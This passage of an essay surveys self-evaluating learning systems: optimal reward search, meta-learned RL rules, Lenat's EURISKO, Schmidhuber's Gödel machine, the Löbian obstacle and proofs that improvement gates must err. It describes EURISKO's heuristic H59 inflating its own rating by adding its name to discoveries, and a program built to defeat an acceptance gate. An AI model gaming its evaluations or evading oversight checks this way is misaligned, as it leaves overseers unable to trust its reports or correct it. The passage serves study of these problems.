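This makes the agents' goals harder to infer, because their evaluations no longer reliably reflect what helped their ancestors, and their behaviour may not reflect their evaluations. The faulty evaluations could also start to matter if the world changed. If a new kind of food appeared and the inborn behaviour didn't cover it, learning would rely on an evaluator that natural selection had stopped maintaining. Learning could also slowly undo the good inborn behaviour, and natural selection would do little to prevent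 this if the agent usually reproduced before that happened.

The evidence for shielding is limited. Ackley and Littman found it in one well-adapted population, which they ran far beyond the original time limit and which eventually died out. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the related Baldwin effect or measured its strength. The rebuilt simulation doesn't settle either question, because its runs stop at 2,000 steps and the original effects appeared over millions of steps.

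### Searching for the best reward

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) searched for the reward function that gives an agent the highest fitness. They start with an agent with a particular way of learning, a range of environments, and a fitness function *F* that scores the agent's whole life history. To test a reward function *r*, they let the agent learn from *r* in a sample of the environments and average the resulting values of *F*. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average. *F* plays no part in the agent's learning.

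In one experiment, the agent lives on a six-by-six grid divided by barriers into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their locations stay fixed during the agent's life but differ between lives. After eating, the agent is not hungry for one step. After drinking, it has a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. It can't eat while thirsty. The agent's fitness rises by 1 for each step on which it isn't hungry, and drinking adds nothing directly.

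Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Agents lived for 75,000 steps. The best reward function was this one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward based only on fitness would be the same whether or not the agent was thirsty, because thirst doesn't enter the fitness function. Many other reward functions beat the best reward of this kind throughout the agent's life, and all of them penalised thirst while the agent was hungry. The best penalty was 0.04, which lowered the reward from −0.01 to −0.05. With some larger penalties, the agent was thirsty much less of the time but didn't eat often enough.

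The bottom row of the table gives a higher reward for being thirsty (1.0) than for not being thirsty (0.5), although thirst prevents the agent from eating again. The table therefore can't be read as a list of what is good for the agent. The agent is rarely in either of these states, so the difference in reward may have little effect on its fitness. As with shielding, selecting an evaluator by its results puts little constraint on the parts that barely affect those results.

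### Why rewarding fitness worked badly

An agent that knew the map and could work out the consequences of every plan wouldn't need a penalty for thirst. If its reward were fitness, it would drink whenever drinking led to more food. The agent in the experiment had to learn this from experience. It used Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation.

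One difficulty is the delay between drinking and eating. The food and water are in different corners, so they are at least five moves apart. Even if the agent goes straight to the food after drinking, it has at best about a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of arriving before it becomes thirsty again. A reward based on fitness doesn't reflect the benefit of drinking until the agent has eaten, and the value of eating then spreads back to drinking only through repeated experience. With the best reward function, the agent benefits from drinking at once, because the penalty for each hungry step falls from 0.05 to 0.01.

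The best reward also makes the agent explore. The agent's estimates for its actions all start between −0.001 and 0.001. If it is hungry and thirsty, tries an action that achieves nothing, and moves its estimate for that action a tenth of the way towards the result, the estimate falls to about −0.005. That is below the estimate for every untried action in the same situation, so next time the agent will usually try something else. The simplest reward based on fitness gives 0 for being hungry, so a failed action leaves the estimate almost unchanged, and the agent may keep repeating it. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why that reward did very poorly.

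Q-learning can eventually find the best behaviour for its reward if it explores enough, but the agent accumulates fitness while it is learning, so a reward that speeds learning can increase its fitness. An agent that learns differently might need a different reward. The best reward therefore depends on the agent's weaknesses as well as on the goal, which makes it harder to infer the goal from the reward.

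A second experiment used a much longer delay. The agent's fitness depended on eating food from boxes, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps, which was half of its life. The best reward favoured opening boxes anyway, and an observer during that period might reasonably have concluded that the agent just liked opening them. This practice meant the agent was ready when food appeared, whereas a reward based only on fitness gave it no reason to practise.

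Engineers can use this result deliberately. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues choose rewards to compensate for an agent's limited computing resources. Because trying every reward function quickly becomes impractical, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) evolves reward functions as programs and finds some that train agents better than the task's own reward. All these methods still need someone to specify the outer score. If that score is a poor proxy for what the designer wants, a more thorough search will find a reward that produces the wrong result more effectively.

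### Learning the learning rule

Junhyuk Oh and colleagues applied the same two-level arrangement to the learning rule itself in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025). In the backgammon program TD-Gammon, a person had chosen what the estimates stood for and the rule for correcting them. Oh and colleagues let a computer find the rule, and did not prescribe a meaning for some of the quantities the rule used.

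Each agent in their system produces a policy, some conventional predictions, and further lists of numbers to which the researchers assigned no meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes in a stretch of the agent's play, including the rewards, and returns targets for the policy and for these unlabelled predictions. The agent changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets. An outer process then adjusts the meta-network so that the agents it trains earn more reward.

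The candidates here are learning rules, which the meta-network's weights determine. The outer process evaluates each rule by the reward that agents following it earn, which comes from the games' own scores. The researchers fixed the games, the scoring and the general design of the networks. Unlike natural selection, the outer process calculates which small changes to the meta-network should increase the agents' reward, so it doesn't have to wait for bad variants to die out.

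The rule discovered on 57 Atari video games outperformed the established methods it was compared with on those games. It also worked well on games not used to discover it. These were a stronger test than the original games, where a rule could succeed by exploiting their quirks.

The researchers can state the outer score exactly but can only partly describe what the unlabelled predictions do. These predictions often changed before large rewards and before changes in how certain the agent was about its next move. The rule also used later predictions to set targets for earlier ones, as Samuel's program had done with its scores. Performance fell when the researchers removed the predictions or stopped the rule from using them to set targets.

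These tests show that the predictions matter and identify some of the information they carry, but they don't give a goal that someone could write down and check in a new game. The game's reward still enters the meta-network directly, so the agent has a closer connection to the outer score than a rat has to its fitness.

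## EURISKO, whose rules rated one another

Oh and colleagues kept the process that judged their learning rules separate from the rules themselves. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, largely removed that separation in a program called EURISKO (Greek for "I discover"). Its heuristics, or rules of thumb, included one to try a more general version of any concept that has few examples. EURISKO used its heuristics to look for new ideas in mathematics, circuit design and other fields, and also to rate, rewrite and delete heuristics.

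The idea came from trouble with an earlier program, AM (Automated Mathematician), the subject of Lenat's dissertation. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that AM started with 115 concepts about sets and several hundred heuristics, and went on to reach numbers, multiplication and primes. But after about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 per cent to below 10. It began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat decided that heuristics written for sets didn't suit the numbers AM was now exploring, and that the next program should also look for new heuristics.

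### One format for concepts and rules

Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program stored everything it worked with as entries with labelled slots. The entry for the union of two sets, for example, had a slot that classed it as an operation on sets and another that gave its Worth, 650 on a scale from 0 to 1000. Each heuristic, or rule, was also an entry with a Worth, and its other slots held its conditions and actions. A rule for modifying promising concepts could therefore modify promising rules too.

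The program selected something to do, did it and reviewed the result. This loop ran at three levels, for choosing a broad topic, a task within the topic and a rule to apply to the task. At the level of tasks, it went like this:

1. The program takes the task with the highest rating and checks whether the reasons for doing it still hold. If its rating drops below that of the next task, it goes back on the list.
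2. The program collects the rules attached to the concept in question, or to more general versions of it, and runs those that apply until time or memory runs out.
3. It reviews how many rules succeeded, how long the task took and whether the task is worth repeating. A failed task usually goes back on the list, along with new tasks that might help it succeed.

Lenat's *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983) sets out the theory behind the program in seven steps, including inventing heuristics and changing how the program represents knowledge. The seventh step is that a body of heuristics is enough to guide all seven. This makes evaluation circular instead of an endless regress, since heuristics judge both concepts and other heuristics of the same kind. The program also stored its loop of selecting, doing and reviewing as an entry, so the rules could in principle rewrite it. Lenat reports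 that in practice this always led to bugs.

Many entries needed two ratings. Worth measured how useful the thing an entry described was in its own field, and MyWorth measured how useful the entry itself had been to the program. Lenat's example is the energy gun, a weapon in a war game that EURISKO played.

| | At first | Later | Why it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 500 | 100 | Ships with energy guns kept losing simulated battles |
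| MyWorth | 500 | 400 | The program looked for analogies with other weapons and found little |

The Worth of energy guns fell for a good reason, because a ship could carry enough armour to be safe from them. But the rule EURISKO derived from this was that a weapon with no chance of hitting at one range probably isn't worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was good advice, although it didn't address the main problem with energy guns.

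A heuristic in EURISKO was a piece of program, so it could change the records that the ratings were based on, whereas an energy gun could change its rating only by doing better in battle.

### What happened to H12

Each heuristic had a quick test for whether it might be relevant to a task and a slower one for whether it really was. The heuristic H12 had often succeeded, and another rule was to generalise anything that often succeeded. A third rule made a variant of H12 by changing the AND that joined the conditions in its quick test to OR.

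Suppose the quick test has two conditions, and out of 100 tasks the first holds in 40, the second in 30 and both in 15. Joining the conditions with AND sends 15 tasks to the slower test, while joining them with OR sends 55. If the same 10 tasks pass the slower test either way, the OR variant makes the program run that test 40 more times without any more tasks passing. Something like this happened with H12. Its variant appeared relevant much more often but was actually relevant no more often, and its quick test was no faster.

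EURISKO deleted the variant and made several new rules, each of which would have prevented its creation. One banned replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, another banned generalising the quick test, and a third banned changing the main connective in any slot. EURISKO couldn't tell from a single failure which ban was right, so it gave each one only some chance of being followed and recorded how it performed. It permanently kept the first ban and a modified version of the second.

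This was sensible, because a ban is hard to test. If the program always obeys it, nobody sees what would have happened without it. Lenat also estimates that testing a rule took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, since a rule might have to produce a dozen concepts before anyone could tell whether it was any good.

The evidence against the variant was fairly solid because it consisted of counts and running times that the program recorded as the variant ran, and nothing in the variant altered them.

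### H59 and the list of discoverers

H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, soon had a Worth of 999. Lenat's group was excited but couldn't see what the rule was doing that was so good. After watching it closely, they found that whenever the program made a conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. (In Johnson's version, the heuristic looked through the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its name in the slot for their creator.)

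If ten other rules each make two highly valued conjectures a day, and every listed discoverer gains 5 points per conjecture, each of those rules gains 10 points a day. H59 is listed as a discoverer of all 20 conjectures, so it gains 100, and it gains even more if the other rules improve. These figures are invented, but any scheme of this kind behaves similarly.

The program may have judged the conjectures correctly. The fault was that it then credited every rule listed under a conjecture, even though any rule could add its name to the list. Better standards for conjectures wouldn't have helped, because H59 added its name only to conjectures that met them.

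A better test of H59 would be to run the program without it and see which discoveries disappear. In this case, no discoveries would disappear. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) recommends similar removal tests to check whether a system has extended its own concepts or only appears to have. But these tests need a separate run for each rule, and they can mislead. If two rules can each make the same discovery, removing either one loses nothing, so both look worthless.

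The heuristic that Johnson says had, in effect, "learned how to cheat" needn't have had anything like an intention. EURISKO produced many variations and raised the ratings of those whose names appeared beside good results, so a variation that wrote its own name there would rise automatically. Being listed as a discoverer was a reasonable proxy for having made a discovery until the program contained a rule that added its own name to the list.

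Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. If he had written a rule to remove undeserved names, for example, another rule could have changed or deleted it. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system couldn't modify.

Samuel had done much the same when he fixed the weight on piece advantage in his checkers program. In both cases the programmer ended the regress by deciding what learning could not change. This was also a retreat for EURISKO, whose versatility Greiner (1981), in *Overview of EURISKO*, attributes to leaving all its processes visible and easy to modify. The Gödel machine instead requires a proof that a change is worthwhile, while some coding agents of 2026 can edit their own improvement procedure.

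Protecting the code stops a rule from rewriting its score, but the rule may still earn undeserved credit by permitted means. Lenat mentions that EURISKO's "new" concepts very often turned out to be equivalent to ones it already had. A rule that kept restating an old success could have earned credit whenever the program failed to recognise the copy. The program also couldn't correct any mistakes in the protected code, so Lenat had to fix those himself.

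### The rule against machine-made rules

In what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment," EURISKO created another heuristic, under which all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. Since this heuristic was machine-made, it applied to itself, and by luck it was among the first that EURISKO eliminated.

It was luck. If there had been 20 machine-made heuristics, including this one, and the program had gone through them in random order, it would have deleted nine or ten others on average before reaching this one, and it might have deleted all 19. Applying a rule to itself may therefore limit the damage rather than prevent it.

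The deletion also doesn't show that the heuristic was wrong. Because the heuristic was itself machine-made, it would have been deleted even if every other machine-made rule had been worthless. Sextus compared the sceptics' slogans to purgative drugs, which are expelled along with what they remove, and the same comparison fits this heuristic.

Elga argued that a fundamental method must exempt itself from doubt to be consistent. If EURISKO's bad rule had been "delete every machine-made rule except this one", it would have been consistent but far more destructive, because it could have deleted all the others and stayed.

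H59 was likely to last longer than the rule against machine-made rules, because H59 raised its own rating and the other rule removed itself. If rules of both kinds keep appearing, a program that relies on its own ratings will accumulate the ones that raise their own ratings, even if they are no more common to begin with. A long-lived rule with a high rating may therefore be useful, or it may just be good at getting high ratings. EURISKO's ratings couldn't distinguish these possibilities for H59, and people discovered the problem by watching the program.

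### An outside contest

EURISKO's best-known success came in the science-fiction war game Traveller. Each entrant in the game's national tournament designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand. EURISKO then designed fleets and simulated battles, and after each battle it looked for differences between the fleets that might explain the result.

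EURISKO turned these differences into candidate rules for design. To choose among them, it first checked old battles. If several rules were left, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others. Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. The program then kept all three designs at a somewhat lower worth and tried something very different next. Johnson counts about 10,000 battles in total, and Lenat puts the computing time at 1,300 hours, which works out to about eight minutes per battle.

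Most entrants in 1981 brought around 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 50 ships in four exchanges of fire, but the opponent lost 19 out of 20. The fleet also included a tiny ship that normal enemies couldn't hit. EURISKO got this idea from a battle in which the other side could never finish off a lifeboat, the only survivor of an otherwise terrible fleet.

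The fleet won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and, according to Johnson, announced the final version only about a week in advance. Much of what EURISKO had learned was now useless or illegal, but some of its more general rules still applied, such as preferring designs that are nearly extreme. The new fleet consisted mostly of fast ships with no armour, and it won again. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he won a third time, so he stopped entering.

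The tournament results served as the anchor here, testing both the fleets and the simulator EURISKO had used to design them. EURISKO is unlikely to have won both tournaments by luck. Each had six knockout rounds, so with even odds in every round, the chance of winning both would be about 1 in 4,000.

The tournament tested fleets rather than heuristics, though, so it couldn't show how much of the success came from making new rules and how much from trying thousands of designs in a good simulator. Lenat's strongest evidence on this point is from another project, in which EURISKO simulated evolving animals. He reports almost no progress when mutations were random, but rapid progress when heuristics guided them. A similar comparison for Traveller would have been more informative than a second tournament win.

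When a crew suffered a hit in the game, its size dropped to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit reduced the crew to 100 and still left enough people to run the ship. Lenat says most of the program's findings were loopholes of this sort and had little to do with real warfare. He didn't mind because his goal was to win the tournament, but the rulebook would have been a poor proxy for someone who wanted to design a better navy.

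### How much of the selection was Lenat's

Lenat reviewed the runs after about every 12 hours of machine time, which would come to about 110 reviews over 1,300 hours. He removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded "those he understood and liked". He divided the credit for the 1981 win roughly 60/40 between himself and EURISKO, but insisted that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, and he spotted errors that would have wasted enormous amounts of its time.

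Nobody can check the 60/40 split, because it's an opinion rather than a measurement. But the description of the work shows that both Lenat and the program evaluated the rules. His preferences were part of the standard the rules had to meet, though they weren't written in any slot. His reviews may also have favoured rules that made sense to him over rules that worked for obscure reasons.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that Jürgen Schmidhuber made a similar point in 1987. He said that systems like EURISKO depended heavily on the user to interpret their output and prune bad heuristics, and had no truly autonomous way to assign credit. Greiner also wrote in March 1981, before the Traveller work, that the user was making almost all the significant changes, though he expected this to change soon.

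EURISKO did less well at its original task of finding heuristics for mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered 1,000 new concepts. It rated 200 of them interesting, and human inspectors later agreed. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful one specific to sets or numbers. Lenat suggests that mathematicians may have left few easy discoveries to make, or that he had organised the mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

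### Why the programs appeared to work

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown argue that the way a program represents its ideas is crucial to what it discovers. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short program in the language Lisp. To test for a "set of sets", it checked that a thing was a set and that each of its members was a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got a test for a list of lists, which also makes sense. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that small changes to short code often produced a sensible new concept. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same kinds of change worked much less often.

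Heuristics had a worse version of this problem. At first their conditions and actions were long blocks of code, some over a page, and altering them almost always produced rubbish. Over six years Lenat's group split these blocks among many specialised slots, reducing the average piece from 60 lines to 3. The old methods of combining and altering code then began to produce useful heuristics again.

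This explanation moves some of the credit from the heuristics to the people who designed the representation, whose choices made many of the candidates good before any rule rated them. Someone who judged AM's heuristics by its early discoveries would therefore have overrated them, much as EURISKO overrated H59. Lenat admits that, seen this way, AM's success looks much more like a fluke.

Critics had trouble working out what AM did. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) write that it performed impressively but that its techniques were somewhat obscure. They use it to illustrate a wider complaint that researchers build impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which leaves others little to build on.

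In page-by-page comments that appear to answer a draft of this criticism, Lenat (1982) concedes that in one sense AM had about 150 rules, not 243, though some of them were very big. Greiner had put the number at 350. Lenat also agrees that the "obscurities" were central to how AM worked, since much of its power came from writing and testing tiny Lisp programs. He had described that process in earlier papers, but a reader who thought of AM as a set of mathematical heuristics could easily miss how much depended on it.

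The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies to explain what worked and what didn't. Such studies would have been difficult for decades, since Lenat kept EURISKO's source code private and later said he had no copy. A reimplementation at MIT in the 1980s got from operations on sets to a concept of number, but AM had already done that without revising its own rules.

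In November 2023, after Lenat's death, a programmer found the code for AM and EURISKO in an archive of Stanford's old computer files. White_Flame describes the find in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* and reports that another user soon ran EURISKO "with almost no changes". That user's version, which seveno4 published as *EURISKO*, includes instructions for running it on a modern computer, but no results. *Eurisko lives*, on a forum for Traveller players, reports that the people working on the code had promised to release the Traveller material later.

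The recovery has so far shown that the program existed and that it runs, but it hasn't reproduced H59 or the winning fleets. Researchers may now be able to run EURISKO with rule-making switched off, or without anyone weeding out rules in the morning, and compare the results. Even that might not settle how it won at Traveller, because Lenat did that work on Xerox machines and the files from Stanford may not contain the same version.

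## The Gödel machine and the limits of self-certification

After the trouble with H59, Lenat prevented EURISKO's rules from changing part of its code. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted a system that could change everything about itself, including the way it changes itself, so he needed another way to prevent damage. The idea of such a system goes back to his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). He argued there that a few algorithms can't capture the essence of learning, because a learner needs many strategies for different situations, so a system would have to learn how to learn. One of his methods evolved both programs and the programs that altered them.

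### Undoing the changes that didn't pay

A change to a learning method is hard to judge because it may help only through later changes it makes possible. In *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) deal with this by measuring everything that happens after a change, up to the present.

Their learner has a single life, in which it collects reward from its environment. Its policy can include instructions that alter the policy, and it saves the old version before each alteration. At intervals it runs the success-story algorithm, which compares the reward per unit of time since the latest surviving change with the rate since the one before. If the rate since the latest change isn't higher, the algorithm restores the older policy and repeats the comparison one change further back. If *R*(*t*)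 is the total reward by time *t*, changes made at times *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on survive only while

*R*(*t*)/*t* < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₁))/(*t* − *t*₁) < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₂))/(*t* − *t*₂) < …

Suppose a learner makes change A at step 100, B at step 200 and C at step 300, and runs a check just before each. Its total reward at those steps is 10, 30 and 60. At step 400 the total is 80, and the learner checks again.

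| Measured from | Reward since then | Steps since then | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of life | 80 | 400 | 0.200 |
| Change A | 70 | 300 | 0.233 |
| Change B | 50 | 200 | 0.250 |
| Change C | 20 | 100 | 0.200 |

The rate since C is lower than the rate since B, so the algorithm undoes C. It keeps B, because 0.250 is more than 0.233, and it keeps A too.

The rate since B includes the bad stretch after C. This is deliberate, since an early change should get credit for what it leads to, but it can also get the blame. If the learner had earned only 2 units after C, the rate since B would have been 0.160 and the rate since A 0.173. The algorithm would then have undone B too, although reward had risen after B and fallen only after C. Because it sees only one lifetime of experience, the algorithm also can't tell a useful change from a useless one that happened to come before an easy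 period.

The learner can influence when the checks take place. This helps when a change's benefits arrive late, but a bad change can also delay the check that would remove it. The reward and the clock come from outside the learner and give the checks a fixed reference point.

In one experiment, a learner worked through five increasingly difficult formulas, ending with (*x* + *y* − *z*)⁸. It learned to compute this almost perfectly after about 10⁸ trials, whereas Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷. It made around 500,000 changes to itself, about 200 of which remained at the end. It made self-modification much more frequent early on, then less frequent when there was little left to learn. In a series of maze tasks, adding the success-story algorithm to another learning method reduced the total search from 1.82 million steps to 0.87 million.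 Schmidhuber and colleagues don't claim that the algorithm finds the best policy, and it cannot keep any changes in an environment where reward declines whatever the learner does.

### Rewriting by proof

The success-story algorithm makes a change first and finds out later whether it was a good one. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, instead describes a program that must prove a rewrite worthwhile before making it. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formulas of arithmetic can refer to themselves. The program works like this:

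1. One part deals with the outside world, using any ordinary learning method.
2. Another part, the proof searcher, generates possible rewrites along with proofs about them.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to a rewrite now yields more expected utility than leaving the program as it is. Utility can be, for example, the total reward from now until the end of the machine's life.
4. When it finds such a proof, the program runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

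A machine that leaves its program as it is continues to search, so a rewrite has to beat whatever the search might find later. Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 1 unit of reward an hour. It has found a rewrite that would double its hourly reward, but installing it would take 10 hours, during which the machine would earn nothing. If the machine keeps searching instead, in 100 hours it will find a rewrite that triples the original hourly reward and takes no time to install.

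| Choice | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep searching | 100 × 1 + 900 × 3 | 2,800 |
| Double, and delete the searcher | 10 × 0 + 990 × 2 | 1,980 |
| Double, and keep the searcher | 10 × 0 + 90 × 2 + 900 × 3 | 2,880 |

Both versions of the doubling rewrite would earn more than the 1,000 units the machine would earn by never changing. But only the version that keeps the searcher would earn more than the machine would by continuing to search, so the machine could prove the required theorem only for that version. It needs to prove only which total is larger, without calculating either exactly. A real machine would rarely be able to predict what its search was about to find, and would have to prove the inequality from much weaker information.

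In Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the expected utility of a rewrite includes the effects of all the later rewrites it leads to. A single proof therefore covers all the meta-levels, which in Schmidhuber's words "are collapsed into one". This avoids a regress in which the machine would need a second method for judging changes to its proof searcher, then a third for judging changes to the second.

### What the proofs start from

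The regress ends in axioms that someone writes before the machine starts. They describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, the machine's initial code, what is known about the environment, and which inputs count as reward. They also include the utility function, ordinary mathematics and probability theory. The machine may later replace its axioms or its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to the current utility function. The first utility function therefore governs the choice of all its successors.

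The Gödel machine is unusual among systems that judge their own methods because anyone can read its goal, but that doesn't make the goal a good one. Schmidhuber mentions an environment in which repeating one action forever, as fast as possible, earns the most reward. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. If the reward was only a proxy for what its designers wanted, the machine would have proved that abandoning whatever the reward left out was an improvement.

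False axioms could also lead to a valid proof of a harmful rewrite. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that proofs about the outside world are no more reliable than statistical estimates, because the proofs depend on arbitrary prior probabilities. Schmidhuber can reply that a proof at least makes its assumptions explicit. But the proof doesn't test them, and someone who cares about results in the world needs them to be true.

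Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. If they contradict one another, the machine can prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite is the best available. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the machine can't check this assumption for itself.

The Gödel machine also has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, and says that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, "humans cannot do much either". That seems too quick, because people often adopt unproven improvements by trying them and keeping what works, as his own success-story algorithm does. The paper is theoretical and leaves open how to choose starting theorems that would make the search practical. Some later coding agents are named after the machine but test their rewrites instead of proving them useful.

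### Why a successor's proofs are hard to trust

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty they called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents it as the problem of an agent that wants to be sure it can trust its future selves to help with its goals.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states Löb's theorem for any system at least as powerful as ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove the statement "if X is provable, then X", it can also prove X. This is surprising, because it seems harmless to believe that whatever one can prove is true. The proof goes as follows, and the system can carry out the reasoning itself.

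1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then X". Gödel's methods make this possible.
2. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then X" is provable as well. It is also provable that L is provable, so X is provable.
3. We assumed that if X is provable, then X. So if L is provable, then X.
4. Step 3 is L, and we have just proved it. So L is provable.
5. By step 3 again, X.

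Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that an act achieves its goal, and it is considering whether to activate a successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. To trust the successor's proofs, the agent must prove, for every act the successor might take, that if the act provably achieves the goal, then it does achieve it. By Löb's theorem, the agent could then prove that all of those acts achieve the goal, including any that don't. An agent with sound axioms therefore can't give its successor this general permission. It could check each act itself, but then there would be little point in having a successor.

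*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that a machine considering changes to its own source code can't affirm even the soundness of the reasoning it uses now. This is a problem for the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But a faster searcher helps only if the rewrites it finds are good, and proving that in general would seem to require the machine to trust its own proofs in exactly the way Löb's theorem rules out. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds for any rewrite with a proof, but the obstacle suggests that many of the most interesting rewrites may not have one.

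One way round the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker set of axioms, since a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But if the first agent starts ten levels up, the chain runs out after ten successors. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents that avoid this. Each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The result is impressive, but it covers successors built to a particular pattern and isn't a reason to trust whatever successor a machine might choose.

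*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first keeps control of what happens. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. That restriction would remove the freedom that distinguished Schmidhuber's design from Lenat's.

Others change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the theorem to three assumptions about what an agent knows or believes, together with the existence of self-referential sentences like L:

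- The agent accepts what follows from the things it accepts.
- If it accepts something, it accepts that it does.
- It accepts everything that its logic proves.

The paper shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they also allow such sentences, and it offers two logics that avoid this. Any logic that avoids the inconsistency must drop or weaken one of the assumptions, all of which look reasonable. Without the second assumption, for example, an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it.

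An agent can also settle for high probability instead of proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that recent successes in AI came from statistical learning, which doesn't require proofs. This approach makes the Löbian obstacle less important, but it also weakens the guarantee that made the Gödel machine attractive.

### A gate that has to err

Engineers who build self-improving programs usually put an automatic check, or gate, between a proposed change and its adoption. The gate might be a set of tests, a learned evaluator or a judge. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else if it must always give an answer and the candidates can be any programs.

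They use a very simple score. A program gets 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain test, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. The existing program, *p*, outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now someone submits this candidate, *q*:

1. When it runs, *q* first works out what the gate's verdict on *q* is, by running a copy of the gate.
2. If the verdict is "accept", *q* outputs 0. If the verdict is "reject", *q* outputs 1.
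3. So if the gate accepts *q*, it has accepted a program that is no better than *p*.
4. If the gate rejects *q*, it has turned away a program that scores 1.

To do this, *q* needs access to its own code, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists. Step 4 holds because the output of *q* depends on the verdict that the gate computes, so if someone ignored a rejection and installed *q* anyway, it would do better than *p*.

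For the argument to hold, the score only has to depend on what a program does, rather than how its code is written, and to rate at least one possible behaviour above another. Both conditions hold for most things anyone would want to measure. The stronger assumptions are that the gate is a program that always stops with an answer, and that the candidates can run for any length of time and can run the gate themselves.

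Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do. Rice's theorem shows only that the task is impossible, while their proof also constructs the candidate that defeats the gate. They then extend the proof to a gate with an easier task, which can read the code that generates the candidates and only has to return one improvement if any exists. This gate also fails. They have also written the main proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

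Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help either if it must still be right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair of programs. An ordinary program could work through all possible sequences of tosses and always give the more likely verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which can't exist. Keeping the gate's code secret makes *q* harder to write, but *q* still exists, and people who see enough verdicts may learn to predict the next one.

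### Bounded tests and what they miss

Real gates have time limits, and these change the result. Suppose a gate runs each candidate for at most 1,000 steps, considers at most 20 candidates, and limits the time spent generating each one. It can run them all and return the first that scores higher than the current program within the limit. This gate always stops, never returns a candidate that fails to beat the current program, and never misses one that does. A candidate like *q* can't defeat it, because running a copy of the gate takes more than 1,000 steps, so the gate cuts *q* off and gives it a score of 0.

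These guarantees apply to the score within the time limit, which is a proxy for the score that matters. Moser and colleagues show how much the two scores can diverge. In their example, each new version of a program loses some slow correct answers but gains a fast correct answer on one task. Here is the example with six tasks.

| Version | Fast correct answers | Slow correct answers | Wrong answers | Score within the limit | True score |
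|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

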